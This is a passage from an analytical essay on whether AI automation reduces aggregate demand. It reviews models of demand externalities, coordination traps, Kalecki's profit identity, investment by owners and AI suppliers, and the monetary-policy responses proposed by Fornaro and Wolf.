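The problem reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs (an income replacement rate, η, above 1). Firms then automate too little, because most of the extra sales from workers' higher incomes go to other firms. With the illustrative values, if displaced workers earned 20% more than before, very many competing firms would each automate 70% of their tasks, although automating 80% would maximize their combined profit.

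Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name building data centers and power supplies as a possible source of such jobs. They still doubt that η will exceed 1, but their evidence comes only from people who lost their jobs. A firm's sales depend on what all workers earn, including those who keep their jobs and get raises because the economy has become more productive.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that automation can raise average wages even as it lowers the labour share. The hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If workers' share of each dollar produced falls from 60 cents to 57, their wage still rises if output per hour grows by more than about 5.3%. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.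 If the actual share is above that level, wages rise if automation lowers it somewhat.

They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. For the US, they credit the falling labour share with about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. These estimates are less secure than the theorem. Their formula for the effect on wages contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. With their fitted values for the US, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars would reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

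Even so, the theorem shows that a falling labour share does not prove that workers have less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model rules out rising wages by assuming that automation adds nothing to output. But Autor and Kausik's argument concerns the average hourly wage, which can rise while total pay falls if people work far fewer hours. It also assumes that new technology or more capital is what lowers the labour share. If firms lower it by using their market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall.

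## Can falling demand push more firms to automate?

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, falling sales give a firm no new reason to automate, so the damage from layoffs adds up, but one firm's layoffs do not cause another's. If falling sales did push firms to automate, a few early layoffs could lead to many more, and each firm's best choice would depend on what it expected the others to do.

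### The big push and its reversal

Economists have long used this kind of dependence to explain why some countries stay poor. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) modelled Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's idea that industrializing many sectors at once can be profitable for all of them, even when no sector could break even by industrializing alone. A modern factory has high fixed costs, so it needs many customers. Its own workers don't provide enough demand, because they spend most of their wages on other firms' products. But if many factories open together, each one's workers buy from the others. The "big push" is the move from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

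Banerjee and Wang argue that generative AI reverses this. The company that develops a model pays the high cost of training it, then charges customers by use. A law office or design studio can buy more AI when orders come in and stop when they don't, but it has to pay its staff even in slow months. The method that employs more people is now the one that needs a large market. A firm that keeps its team helps other firms afford theirs, and if many firms automate, the market may become too small to support the remaining teams.

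### How two outcomes can both be stable

Every firm in Banerjee and Wang's model uses AI. The choice is whether AI assists a full team or replaces part of it. A firm's gain from keeping the full team is

G(x) = κM(x) − dℓw

Here x is the share of firms that keep full teams, and M(x) is the size of the local market, which grows with x because workers spend some of their pay there. A full team earns an extra margin κ on each unit of demand, for example because customers pay more for checked or customized work. The letter ℓ, which stood for the demand loss in earlier formulas, is now the number of workers in a full team. Automation would remove a share d of these workers, each paid a wage w. The first term is therefore what those workers bring in, and the second is what they cost.

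The table shows this calculation with values from Banerjee and Wang's central case, scaled so that a full team's payroll is 100. Outside customers contribute 200 to the local market, every 100 of wages adds 61, κ is 0.15, and automation would remove 37.5% of the team. Wages stay fixed.

| | All other firms keep full teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the local market (M) | 261 | 238.1 |
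| Extra margin from a full team (κM) | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| Pay that automation would save (dℓw) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gain from keeping the full team (G) | +1.7 | −1.8 |

A firm does best by keeping its team if the other firms keep theirs, and by automating if they automate, so both outcomes are stable. The tipping point is when 52% of firms have full teams, where a firm would do equally well either way.

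Although each firm has little at stake in its own choice, the firms have more at stake together. The model implies that if the firms at least broke even with full teams, each is at least 7 poorer once all have automated. Any firm that then rehired alone would lose still more.

Both outcomes are possible only if automation would remove between 35.9% and 39.2% of each team. Below that range, a full team covers its cost even in the shrunken market. Above it, each firm automates even if no other firm does, so automating is again a dominant strategy, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

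This range is very narrow, and its position depends on a number that nobody has measured. Banerjee and Wang took the ratio of revenue to payroll from US census data on professional services, and used estimates of how many other jobs a new local job supports to set the effect of wages on local demand. They chose the value of κ for illustration. The range runs from 18.7% to 19.4% with their low values for all three, and from 55% to 63% with their high values.

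If wages can fall, the range narrows further, because layoffs make teams cheaper to keep. If a 10% fall in employment lowers wages by about 1.6%, the range in the central case shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. If it lowers them by about 2.4%, the range disappears under the paper's formulas.

New jobs have a similar effect. In the example, if displaced workers quickly recover more than about 52% of their lost pay in other local jobs, a full team is worth keeping whatever the other firms do. That threshold is much lower than in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where the over-automation gap closes only when workers recover all of their lost pay. The new jobs must be local, because a worker who moves to another city for the same salary doesn't help the shops left behind.

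The argument also fails for businesses where AI serves an additional customer at least as profitably as a full team would, because a larger market gives them no reason to keep people. Banerjee and Wang call this offensive automation. Defensive automation attracts a firm because it can then survive on fewer customers. Offensive automation in one sector can still reduce local incomes enough to trigger defensive automation in another. For instance, layoffs at a software contractor might leave a nearby design studio unable to afford its staff.

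### Inherited staff and expectations

If firms look only at current profits, their initial staffing determines the outcome. Below the tipping point, each firm that reviews its staffing automates, which shrinks the market for the next. Above it, firms rebuild their teams. Better AI raises the tipping point by lowering κ, so an improvement can set off a wave of layoffs that continues after the AI has stopped improving.

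If firms look ahead, their expectations can matter more than the starting point. A firm that cannot reorganize again for some time has to consider how large its market will be until then. It may automate while the market is still healthy because it expects other firms to automate, and their layoffs then shrink the market as it expected.

Suppose firms reorganize every two years on average, value next year's profits 5% less than this year's, and can switch at no cost. With the tipping point at 52%, Banerjee and Wang's formulas then imply that either a wave of layoffs or a wave of rehiring could be self-fulfilling if between about 8% and 99% of firms start with full teams. But switching is rarely free, and if severance and rebuilding a team together cost more than about a third of the team's yearly payroll, no starting point allows both outcomes.

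Random shocks to profitability can also determine whether firms automate. Banerjee and Wang show that only one outcome is possible if firms can reorganize very quickly and the shocks are sometimes large enough to make one choice best regardless of what other firms do. Firms keep their teams if the tipping point is below 50% and automate if it is above. In the example it is just above 50%, so firms automate, although keeping their teams would also have been stable without the shocks.

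When falling demand pushes firms to automate, a temporary subsidy can undo the damage. Once every firm in the example has automated, a subsidy of slightly more than 1.8% of payroll would make it worthwhile to rebuild a team. The government could stop paying when more than 52% of firms had rebuilt, because demand would then be high enough for the rest to do so without the subsidy. If firms might still panic, it would have to pay for longer, until enough had rebuilt that panic alone could not start another wave of automation. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms would automate again once the subsidy ended. In the earlier example with ten firms, a subsidy would have to exceed the 52 that each gains by automating, and continue indefinitely.

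### A spiral without a brake?

The best-known account of such a wave, CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is a fictional memo to investors from June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The firm published it in February and called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that it may have contributed to that week's fall in the stock market.

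In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that sell to consumers respond to weaker sales by buying more AI. Companies that sell to businesses do the same. ServiceNow, which charges for its software by the number of users, loses 15% of its licences at clients that have cut 15% of their staff, then lays off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. CitriniResearch says the loop has "no natural brake". Companies keep buying AI even in a recession, which would normally stop them from investing, because AI replaces an expense they already have. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall by $15 million.

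The argument also has a gap. A company that could save $15 million a year by replacing staff would want to do so in good times too, so weak sales are not needed to explain the decision. Banerjee and Wang use the fixed cost of a team to explain why weak sales matter. The wave of automation they describe ends once every firm has automated. By then, the local market in the example is about 9% smaller, and it shrinks no further because the remaining workers and outside customers keep spending.

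Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, wrote down a version of the spiral in which it may or may not stop. The labour share falls as AI takes over tasks, and it falls faster when disappointing sales squeeze profit margins and lead firms to automate more. New tasks for people push it back up. This gives three possibilities:

- If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share does not fall.
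- If AI takes over tasks faster than that, but its capabilities grow more slowly than a certain threshold, the labour share settles at a lower level.
- If AI's capabilities grow faster than the threshold, the labour share heads towards zero unless the government intervenes.

The threshold is higher when more new tasks appear. Slow adoption also helps, because it gives people and institutions more time to adapt. Falling prices help too, if they raise what wages can buy by more than automation lowers wages. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median run, new tasks made up for the lost ones, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That 14% depends on which assumptions Chen sampled, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

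Chen's paper is more useful for its list of what could stop a spiral than for its calculation of when one would start, because the exact threshold is unreliable. With Chen's own values, the formula gives a threshold of about 44% annual growth in AI capability, so even the 40% scenario, which the paper presents as explosive, should settle down. In the proof as written, a stronger tendency to replace workers makes the economy more stable, but the text claims the opposite. Chen also estimates that AI will take over only about half of all tasks in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a labour share of zero.

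### The reply from Citadel Securities

Two days after the scenario appeared, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026) that the spiral does have natural brakes. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again because the remaining users have less to gain. Survey data showed no jump in the share of people using AI daily at work, but the data are from early 2026 and are a poor guide to how fast AI agents have spread since.

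Flight's most useful argument is that rapid automation drives up the price of computing power by increasing demand for it. Once AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies stop replacing people on that task. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the price of AI does not depend on how many firms use it. If the price rose with each firm that automated, the next firm would have less reason to follow. This slows automation only if demand for computing power grows faster than AI developers can lower the cost of each task. Chen assumes that the cost of AI falls by 30% a year.

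Flight also objected that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because national accounts record every sale as somebody's spending. This is true, but the scenario is mostly consistent with it. Companies are spending record sums on data centers while output is still growing, and output falls too when consumer demand collapses. Demand can also fall in one market without falling in total. Banerjee and Wang's local firms lose customers even though all the money is still being spent somewhere.

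Flight concluded that AI would cause a lasting slump only if adoption sped up, AI replaced nearly all labor, computing power was unlimited, there was hardly any new investment and the government did not respond. These conditions are too strict for testing whether firms harm one another, because Flight asks what would bring down a whole economy. Banerjee and Wang's firms get stuck in the worse outcome when each replaces little more than a third of its team.

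### Do recessions speed up automation?

Past recessions can help show whether weak demand leads firms to automate. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a study in which the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu looked at US jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. The share of Americans working in these jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88% of the decline came during recessions or in the months just before or after them.

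Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared places, which gives better evidence than timing alone that weak demand was the cause. Employers in US metropolitan areas hit hard by the Great Recession of 2007–2009 raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015 and was greatest in routine office occupations. The areas and firms where requirements rose more also had more capital investment. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a shift to technology that replaces routine work and to the more skilled people who use it.

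The change outlasted the recession, which fits Banerjee and Wang's account, in which firms do not rebuild their teams after the original shock has passed. It fits other explanations equally well. According to Dutta, who summarized the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn favor the view that recessions close down old-fashioned firms and leave the market to modern ones. In that case, the change could have happened without any firm changing its approach to automation. Firms may also use a recession to make changes they had already planned. Neither study tested the other half of the spiral, whether the automation then reduced demand enough to make more firms automate.

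A recession could also slow automation by leaving businesses with less money for new technology, as NPR points out. This matters less for AI that firms pay for as they use it than for industrial robots, which they have to buy before saving anything. But firms would still need money to reorganize their work around AI.

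## Does the money saved on wages return as spending?

When a firm replaces a worker who earned 100 with AI that costs 40, the worker's lost wages go to others. The AI supplier receives 40, and the other 60 goes to the firm's owners as profit, or to its customers if competition forces the firm to lower its price. If they together spent as much of the 100 as the worker did, at the same businesses and just as soon, firms as a group would lose no sales and could not hurt one another by automating.

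The most serious objection to the idea that automating firms shrink their own market is that owners and AI suppliers may spend the money saved on wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas exclude this possibility in their basic model, where neither group spends anything on the industry's products. In a real economy they spend something, so the answer depends on how much they spend, where and how soon.

### Kalecki's profit identity

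An old equation shows what all firms together earn. Levy (2001), in *Profits*, gives the simplest version, which the Polish economist Michal Kalecki wrote for an economy with no government or foreign trade, where workers spend everything they earn:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

Investment here means spending on new buildings, equipment and software, not buying shares. Kalecki derived the equation in the 1930s, but Jerome Levy, an American businessman, had already worked it out between 1908 and 1914, as *Profits* recounts.

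The equation is an identity, so it follows from definitions alone. Firms sell their final output to workers, to owners, or to other firms that are investing. This revenue becomes either wages or profits, so wages plus profits must equal workers' consumption plus owners' consumption plus investment. If workers spend exactly what they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out.

heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* reaches the same result by asking who sells to whom. Firms that make goods for workers get back the wages they pay their own staff, so their profit equals the wages that all other firms pay. One firm's payroll is therefore another firm's profit, which is also the idea behind the demand externality.

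Suppose workers in such an economy earn 700, owners consume 100 and firms invest 200. Firms sell 1,000 worth of goods and make a profit of 300. If they all automate and cut total wages by 200, workers spend 200 less. Sales fall to 800, wages fall to 500, and profits are still 300.

A general wage cut therefore need not lower total profits, but it doesn't raise them either unless owners consume more or firms invest more. Each firm may have expected to keep what it saved on wages, but together the firms lose as much in sales as they save.

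The identity cannot be used to predict what owners and firms will do. If the fall in sales leads firms to cancel 50 of investment, profits drop to 250. If they invest 50 more, for example in data centers, profits rise to 350, even though workers are poorer. We have also assumed that workers spend exactly what they earn. If laid-off workers instead live on savings, firms stop paying their wages but keep selling to them until the savings run out.

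### Where the money goes in the two-firm example

In the earlier example, two firms lowered their combined profit from 160 to 120 by paying 40 for AI to do a job that had paid 100. Kalecki's identity does not rule this out, because it applies to a whole economy and the example covers one industry.

The two workers used to earn 200 between them, of which they spent 160 in the industry and 40 elsewhere. After automating, the firms pay 80 to AI suppliers, who spend none of it in the industry. The amount that leaves the industry rises from 40 to 80, so the firms' combined profit falls by 40.

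The table adds the businesses outside the industry. It assumes that AI suppliers pay no wages and that the other businesses' costs, everyone's investment and owners' consumption stay the same.

| Group | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| The two firms that automate | −40 |
| Other businesses where their workers shopped | −40 |
| AI suppliers | +80 |
| All firms together | 0 |

All these firms together save 200 in wages and lose 200 in sales, as the identity requires. The two firms have still made themselves poorer, but their loss is part of the AI suppliers' gain.

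This also explains why the firms in that example end up poorer only if AI costs more than 20. Each worker used to spend 20 outside the industry, so if AI costs less than that, automation reduces the money leaving the industry.

The result would change if AI suppliers were also customers. If they and their staff spent half of the 80 in the industry, the two firms would return to their starting profit of 160. If they spent more, the firms would gain by automating together.

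Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's assumptions are hard to combine. An industry that receives half or more of workers' income must sell a large share of what consumers buy. The engineers who develop AI, the electricians who wire data centers and the shareholders who own them also rent homes and buy groceries, so the broader the industry, the less plausible it is that none of their money comes back to it. That assumption is more plausible for a narrower industry, but such an industry also depends less on its own workers' spending.

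### How much of their profits owners spend

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later let owners spend a fixed share of their profits on the industry's products. They call this capital-income recycling. Automating a task removes ℓ of workers' spending and adds the cost saving s to profits. With every task equally easy to automate, owners' spending makes up for the loss, and so removes the externality, if

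recycling rate ≥ ℓ/s

In the two-firm example, the demand loss is 80 and the saving is 60, so owners would have to spend 133% of the saving to replace the lost demand, which the model rules out. With the paper's illustrative values, the demand loss is 0.35 and the saving is 0.7, so they would have to spend 50%. Workers spend the same share with these values, but owners usually spend a smaller share of their income than workers do.

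Even this condition is too weak when some tasks are harder to automate than others, because integration costs then use up part of the saving. At the joint optimum, automating one more task adds only ℓ to profits after integration costs, so owners would have to spend all of that gain in the industry to replace what workers no longer spend. With ten firms and the illustrative values, if owners spent half of their profits in the industry, the over-automation gap would narrow only from 31.5 to 28.6 percentage points.

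Owners' spending also cannot turn a fall in the firms' combined profit into a rise if they spend a fixed share of their profits. They bought the firms' products before automation too, so their spending raises profits both before and after. In the two-firm example, combined profit falls from 160 to 120 without owner spending. If the owners spent half of their profits in the industry, it would fall from 320 to 240. To prevent the fall, they would have to spend a larger share after automation than before.

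Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates how much more US shareholders would spend if AI made their shares more valuable. The wealthiest tenth of Americans hold about 87% of corporate shares and mutual funds. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the fifth of households with the highest incomes spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, while other households spend 7.5 cents. Bayraktar applies the lower spending rate to the wealthiest tenth and the higher rate to everyone else, and finds that an extra dollar of AI wealth adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. More than half of that comes from the other 90% of Americans, who own about 13% of the shares.

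The 1.6 cents is spending per dollar of wealth, which is the present value of many years of profits, so it can't be compared directly with spending per dollar of yearly wages. If AI permanently raised profits by $1 a year, and the stock market valued this at 20 times the yearly amount, share owners would be $20 richer. At Bayraktar's rate they would spend about 33 cents more, presumably each year. Workers would have spent much more of a dollar in wages, but the gap is far smaller than it would be if share owners spent only 1.6 cents.

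Bayraktar also calculates whether AI's gains currently make up for its harm to exposed workers. For each dollar of AI wealth, the calculation adds the 1.6 cents and 0.5 cents in general wage gains, then subtracts 2.5 cents in wages lost by exposed workers. The gains cover about 86% of the losses. However, Bayraktar assumed the two wage figures rather than estimating them, and the total turns positive if general wage gains are 0.86 cents instead of 0.5. The calculation also subtracts all of the lost wages, not only the part that workers would have spent. It therefore gives little evidence on whether total spending has fallen.

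The results of Bayraktar's full model vary widely with its assumptions. In a pessimistic scenario, automation roughly halves consumption in the long run. In an optimistic one, consumption rises by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, although low-skilled people with little wealth still consume about 17% less. In both scenarios, prices adjust until firms have sold everything they make, so a shortage of customers causes neither result. The pessimistic result depends on assumptions such as AI making old equipment obsolete and pushing more people into low-skilled work.

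### When customers receive the saving

If competition makes firms pass the saving on, customers pay lower prices. Many customers are workers, who spend more of an extra dollar than shareholders do. A family that pays $50 less for repairs can spend $50 on something else the same month. Lower prices therefore restore total spending faster than dividends or rising share prices do.

Price cuts do less for the firms that automated, because those firms give up the money they saved on wages. Their customers may also spend the difference elsewhere. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives the example of artificial light. Around 1800, a household paid a full day's wage for its lighting. By the 1990s, light was 40,000 times cheaper in real terms, but people did not use 40,000 times as much of it. Imas argues from this that people can have enough of a product,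 however cheap it becomes. If they buy new products with the money they save, the economy keeps growing while the old industry shrinks.

### AI suppliers and investment

Owners can also invest their profits. In Kalecki's identity, a dollar of investment adds as much to profits as a dollar of owners' consumption. Firms therefore don't have to lose sales when rich owners consume very little, as long as somebody uses the owners' savings to build something. Buying existing shares is not enough, because it only passes the money to the seller, who may not spend it either.

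Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models how owners' savings can support investment when AI moves income from workers to owners. Owners save more as they get richer, which lowers the long-run interest rate and makes it affordable to maintain a larger stock of data centers, buildings and machines. The economy can settle in a state with little capital and hardly any AI, or in one with a lot of both. Caballero finds that wages are higher in the second state, although workers receive a smaller share of national income.

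The higher wages may be slow to arrive. Wages depend on how much conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, the economy has for each unit of work done by people or AI. In Caballero's equations, this ratio stays constant while AI is spreading, so wages stay flat. They rise again only after the spread of AI reaches its limit, as firms keep adding conventional capital.

The economy may never reach the second state. If it starts in the first, investors who value companies correctly never invest enough to get it there. Investors have to remain too optimistic until firms have built enough capital. If share prices correct before then, investment collapses and the economy returns to the first state. Owners fund the expansion by consuming less while it lasts.

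Caballero assumes that every worker has a job and that investment absorbs whatever owners save. The model therefore shows what can happen if savings find a profitable use, but not that they will. It is still a good argument against the claim that owners' low consumption must cause a slump, since investment can keep demand up.

Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, is more pessimistic about this kind of investment. A typical large data center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion but employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman cites an estimate that the largest data-center companies will spend over $10 trillion through 2032, and calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people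 than it would have in other industries.

Krugman expects lower demand for labor to reduce wages and workers' bargaining power, not to leave ten million more people unemployed. The calculation counts the people who work with the finished equipment but not those who build it. While a data center is under construction, the $8.2 billion pays builders, engineers and chip makers, who spend part of it. A construction boom can therefore hide a fall in demand for labor until the building stops.

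According to Krugman, AI companies are taking capital away from other uses. If so, that weakens the case that investment will replace workers' spending. If a company builds a data center and others cancel factories worth the same amount, total investment stays the same and profits don't rise as a result. Imports weaken the case further, because when a US company buys chips made in Taiwan, the purchase counts as US investment but the money goes to a foreign producer.

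Krugman and Caballero may be describing different stages of the AI boom. Caballero expects AI to increase the amount of conventional capital, which seems to contradict Krugman. But in Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the boom, which would make other investment more expensive, and fall only after the economy has built up enough capital. Krugman describes an economy in the middle of the boom.

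### From "cannot" to "need not"

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have weakened their claims since they first published the paper. In the March 2026 abstract, they wrote that changes in wages and the entry of new firms "cannot eliminate" the problem, and that only a tax on automation could. But in the body of the paper, they acknowledged that owners' spending could remove the externality if the cost saving was larger than the demand loss.

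When Ganz quoted the abstract in August, it no longer had the word "only" in the sentence about the tax, and it described the setting as a "transitioning economy". It still contained "cannot", which became "need not" in the version of 20 November.

That version also adds general equilibrium, meaning that the model tracks all income to the people who receive it and lets prices, wages and spending affect one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas now say that the externality "can survive in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions". Adjustment frictions are whatever keeps an economy from adapting immediately. For example, a laid-off accountant may need a year to find work, and a company may need three years to turn its profits into a new building. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas thank Caballero, among others, in the revised paper.

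The November claim is weaker than the March claim, but it makes the argument stronger. The March claim was open to the objection that somebody always receives the money. The November claim holds even if somebody does, provided the new spending arrives too late or in the wrong place to replace the old. The severity of the problem then depends on how long the economy takes to adjust.

A short adjustment would not leave owners poorer for long. Suppose spending in the two-firm example recovered completely after three years. Together, the firms would earn 40 a year less than at the start for those three years, then 120 a year more if competition did not force them to lower their prices. They would recover the total loss of 120 within a year. They might still have earned more by automating later or more gradually. So the revised claim is compatible with firms automating too fast, but it does not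 by itself imply that owners lose in the long run.

### Could the whole economy shrink?

Imas models a hypothetical economy in which most of the money saved on wages doesn't return as spending. Workers spend 90% of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20%. People also buy a fixed amount regardless of income, called baseline consumption. At the start, labor receives 60% of national income, baseline consumption is 38 and GDP is 100. Then AI cuts labor's share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. GDP falls to about 52, even though the economy can now produce far more.

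A much smaller fall in labor's share would be enough to shrink GDP. If baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40, Imas's formula implies that GDP shrinks as soon as labor's share drops below about 57%. If cheaper goods led people to more than double their baseline consumption, GDP would not fall even if labor's share dropped to zero. The result therefore depends mostly on how much more people want to buy when prices fall. The basic model also leaves out investment, so whatever owners save is lost to the economy.

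In a second version, Imas includes investment, which starts at 15% of GDP. After the same collapse in wages, investment would have to exceed 50% to keep GDP at 100. Companies that expect few customers will invest that much only if borrowing becomes cheap enough to make it worthwhile. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, GDP drops to about 37.

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. In "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young workers save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings pay for the country's machines and buildings. As software replaces workers, wages fall and so do savings. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, automation leaves people permanently better off. More consumption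 would make this problem worse, even though too little consumption is the problem in Imas's own model.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink. Both models assume that machines take over almost all work and that governments do nothing about it. They also leave out the new products that people with money have always come to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Imas still expects weak demand to slow growth, possibly to the lower end of current forecasts.

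## Can central banks and governments keep demand up?

The economies in Imas's models shrink only if governments do nothing. A central bank can respond to weak spending by lowering interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for a house or a factory. A government can also cut taxes or spend more. Many economists therefore see a general shortage of demand, in which businesses across the economy have too few customers, as a policy failure rather than an unavoidable result of automation.

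*The Accidental Theorist*, Krugman's 1997 magazine column, imagines an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns, which people always buy together. Half of its 120 workers make hot dogs and half make buns. Each makes one item a day, so the economy produces 60 pairs. If a new method lets each hot dog maker produce two a day, 30 people can make all 60 hot dogs, and the other 30 have nothing to do. But the 120 workers could now make 80 pairs a day, with 40 on hot dogs and 80 on buns. Everyone keeps a job if customers buy the 20 extra pairs, and lower interest rates or taxes can help make that happen.

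Such policies can raise output only up to a limit. As Harvard Business Review's *How Fast Can the U.S. Economy Grow?* (1997) explains, once nearly everyone who wants a job has one, growth can come only from higher productivity or a larger workforce. Automation raises that limit, so it should give a central bank more room to encourage spending.

But labor is the only input in the hot dog economy, so nobody earns income from owning machines. The worry about AI is that it moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it.

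### How automation can cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn. Owners hold all the machines and save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Wages in dollars adjust slowly, so people who want to work may not find jobs. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, and firms automate all of these tasks because machines are cheaper.

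The capital share, meaning the part of national income that goes to owners, equals the share of tasks that machines do. Because workers spend exactly what they earn, Kalecki's identity applies:

capital share × output = owners' consumption + investment

Fornaro and Wolf first consider the case where the central bank does not respond and the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) stays fixed. With their values, owners receive 40 of an output of 100, consuming 10.7 and investing 29.3. AI then raises the capital share from 0.40 to 0.43, so owners would receive 43 if output stayed at 100. With investment unchanged, they would consume only about 0.1 more, because they spend about one cent of each extra dollar of wealth. Goods worth 2.9 would go unsold.

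Firms therefore produce less, which lowers incomes and reduces sales further. Output stops falling when owners' income is back at 40, the only level that matches what they consume and invest at that interest rate. With a capital share of 0.43, this means an output of 40/0.43, or 93. So output changes by the ratio of the old capital share to the new one:

new output / old output = 0.40/0.43 = 0.93

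The result is the same if firms can change how much they invest. They want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but they also want fewer because they expect weaker sales. In this model, the two effects cancel exactly.

The table compares this slump with the long-run outcome if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The figures follow from the paper's formulas and values.

| | Before | Fixed real interest rate | Full employment |
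|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 36 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |

Potential output is what the economy could produce with everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf chose their model's values so that potential output eventually rises by 10%, but most of this gain depends on firms adding more machines. With only the machines they had at the start, it would rise by about 0.6%. The slump wastes the labor of people who lose their jobs and stops firms from buying the machines that would produce most of the gain.

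The 10% gain is an illustration, not a forecast. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of values "highly speculative" and note that Acemoglu expects AI to raise output by about 1% over a decade. At a fixed real interest rate, the 7% fall depends only on the change in the capital share, not on whether the gain is 10% or some other size.

### The paradox of productivity

Firms in this model also ignore the demand externality, so adopting a better technology can lower sales even for the firms that automate. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity."

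Buyers divide their total spending equally among all tasks, so when output falls by 7%, every firm's revenue falls by 7%. A firm that automates and cuts its price by less than 7% therefore sells fewer units. But with the paper's values, machines reduce the cost of a newly automated task by about 23%. The firm then sells about 21% more units, but its revenue is still 7% lower.

Fornaro and Wolf also write that automation can lower firms' profits, but this does not follow from their equations. Competition keeps every firm's price equal to its cost, so firms make no profit beyond the normal return on their machines, before or after automation. Owners' total income from those machines stays at 40, so owners would gain nothing by agreeing not to automate, although they would gain if policy restored demand. Workers bear the whole loss, with their income falling by about 12%.

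The paper describes the slump as a coordination failure. The slump does not meet the stricter definition, which requires several possible equilibria, because machines are cheaper than workers whatever other firms do.

### What changes when the central bank aims for full employment

If the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Investment leads the boom because firms need more machines to make full use of the new technology. Workers' consumption falls at first because their share of income has dropped and output has barely risen. In the long run, their consumption is about 4.5% above its starting level because they receive a smaller share of a much larger output.

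In this model, the central bank prevents a slump largely by convincing firms that it will keep interest rates low enough years from now. It does not have to cut rates at first, because firms that expect strong sales invest so much that the natural rate (the real interest rate consistent with full employment) initially rises. The natural rate falls later, when the investment boom has ended and owners' low consumption begins to hold back demand. With the paper's values, the real return on capital starts at 5.5% and needs to fall to about 4.7% in the long run; if it stays at 5.5%, the economy falls into the slump.

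The model's firms respond strongly to interest rates, since a difference of 0.8 percentage points separates an output of 93 from one of 110. If real firms respond less, the central bank would have to cut rates further to have the same effect.

The central bank may face inflation before it needs low rates. When machines take over tasks, firms need fewer workers at the current wage, so keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall. Wages in dollars rarely fall, so prices have to rise instead. Higher productivity pushes prices down, but most of the productivity gain comes later, once firms have built the new machines. If the whole change happened at once, before firms could add any machines, real wages would have to fall by about 4.4%, so prices would rise by about 4.6% if wages in dollars stayed the same. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, AI spreads over several years, so prices rise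 more gradually, and inflation later drops slightly below the central bank's target.

A central bank that refused to accept any extra inflation would have to keep interest rates high at the start, and some people would lose their jobs. The conflict between limiting inflation and protecting jobs is worst for what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without raising productivity much.

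The later fall in the natural rate creates a different problem. A central bank cannot cut its interest rate far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. If an economy needs a lower rate than this, it falls into a liquidity trap, in which output stays too low even though the central bank has cut its rate as far as it can. Fornaro and Wolf simulate a trap by assuming that safe bonds pay a real rate of 0.5% at the start. Their formulas imply that the rate needed for full employment falls to about −0.4%, which the central bank cannot reach.

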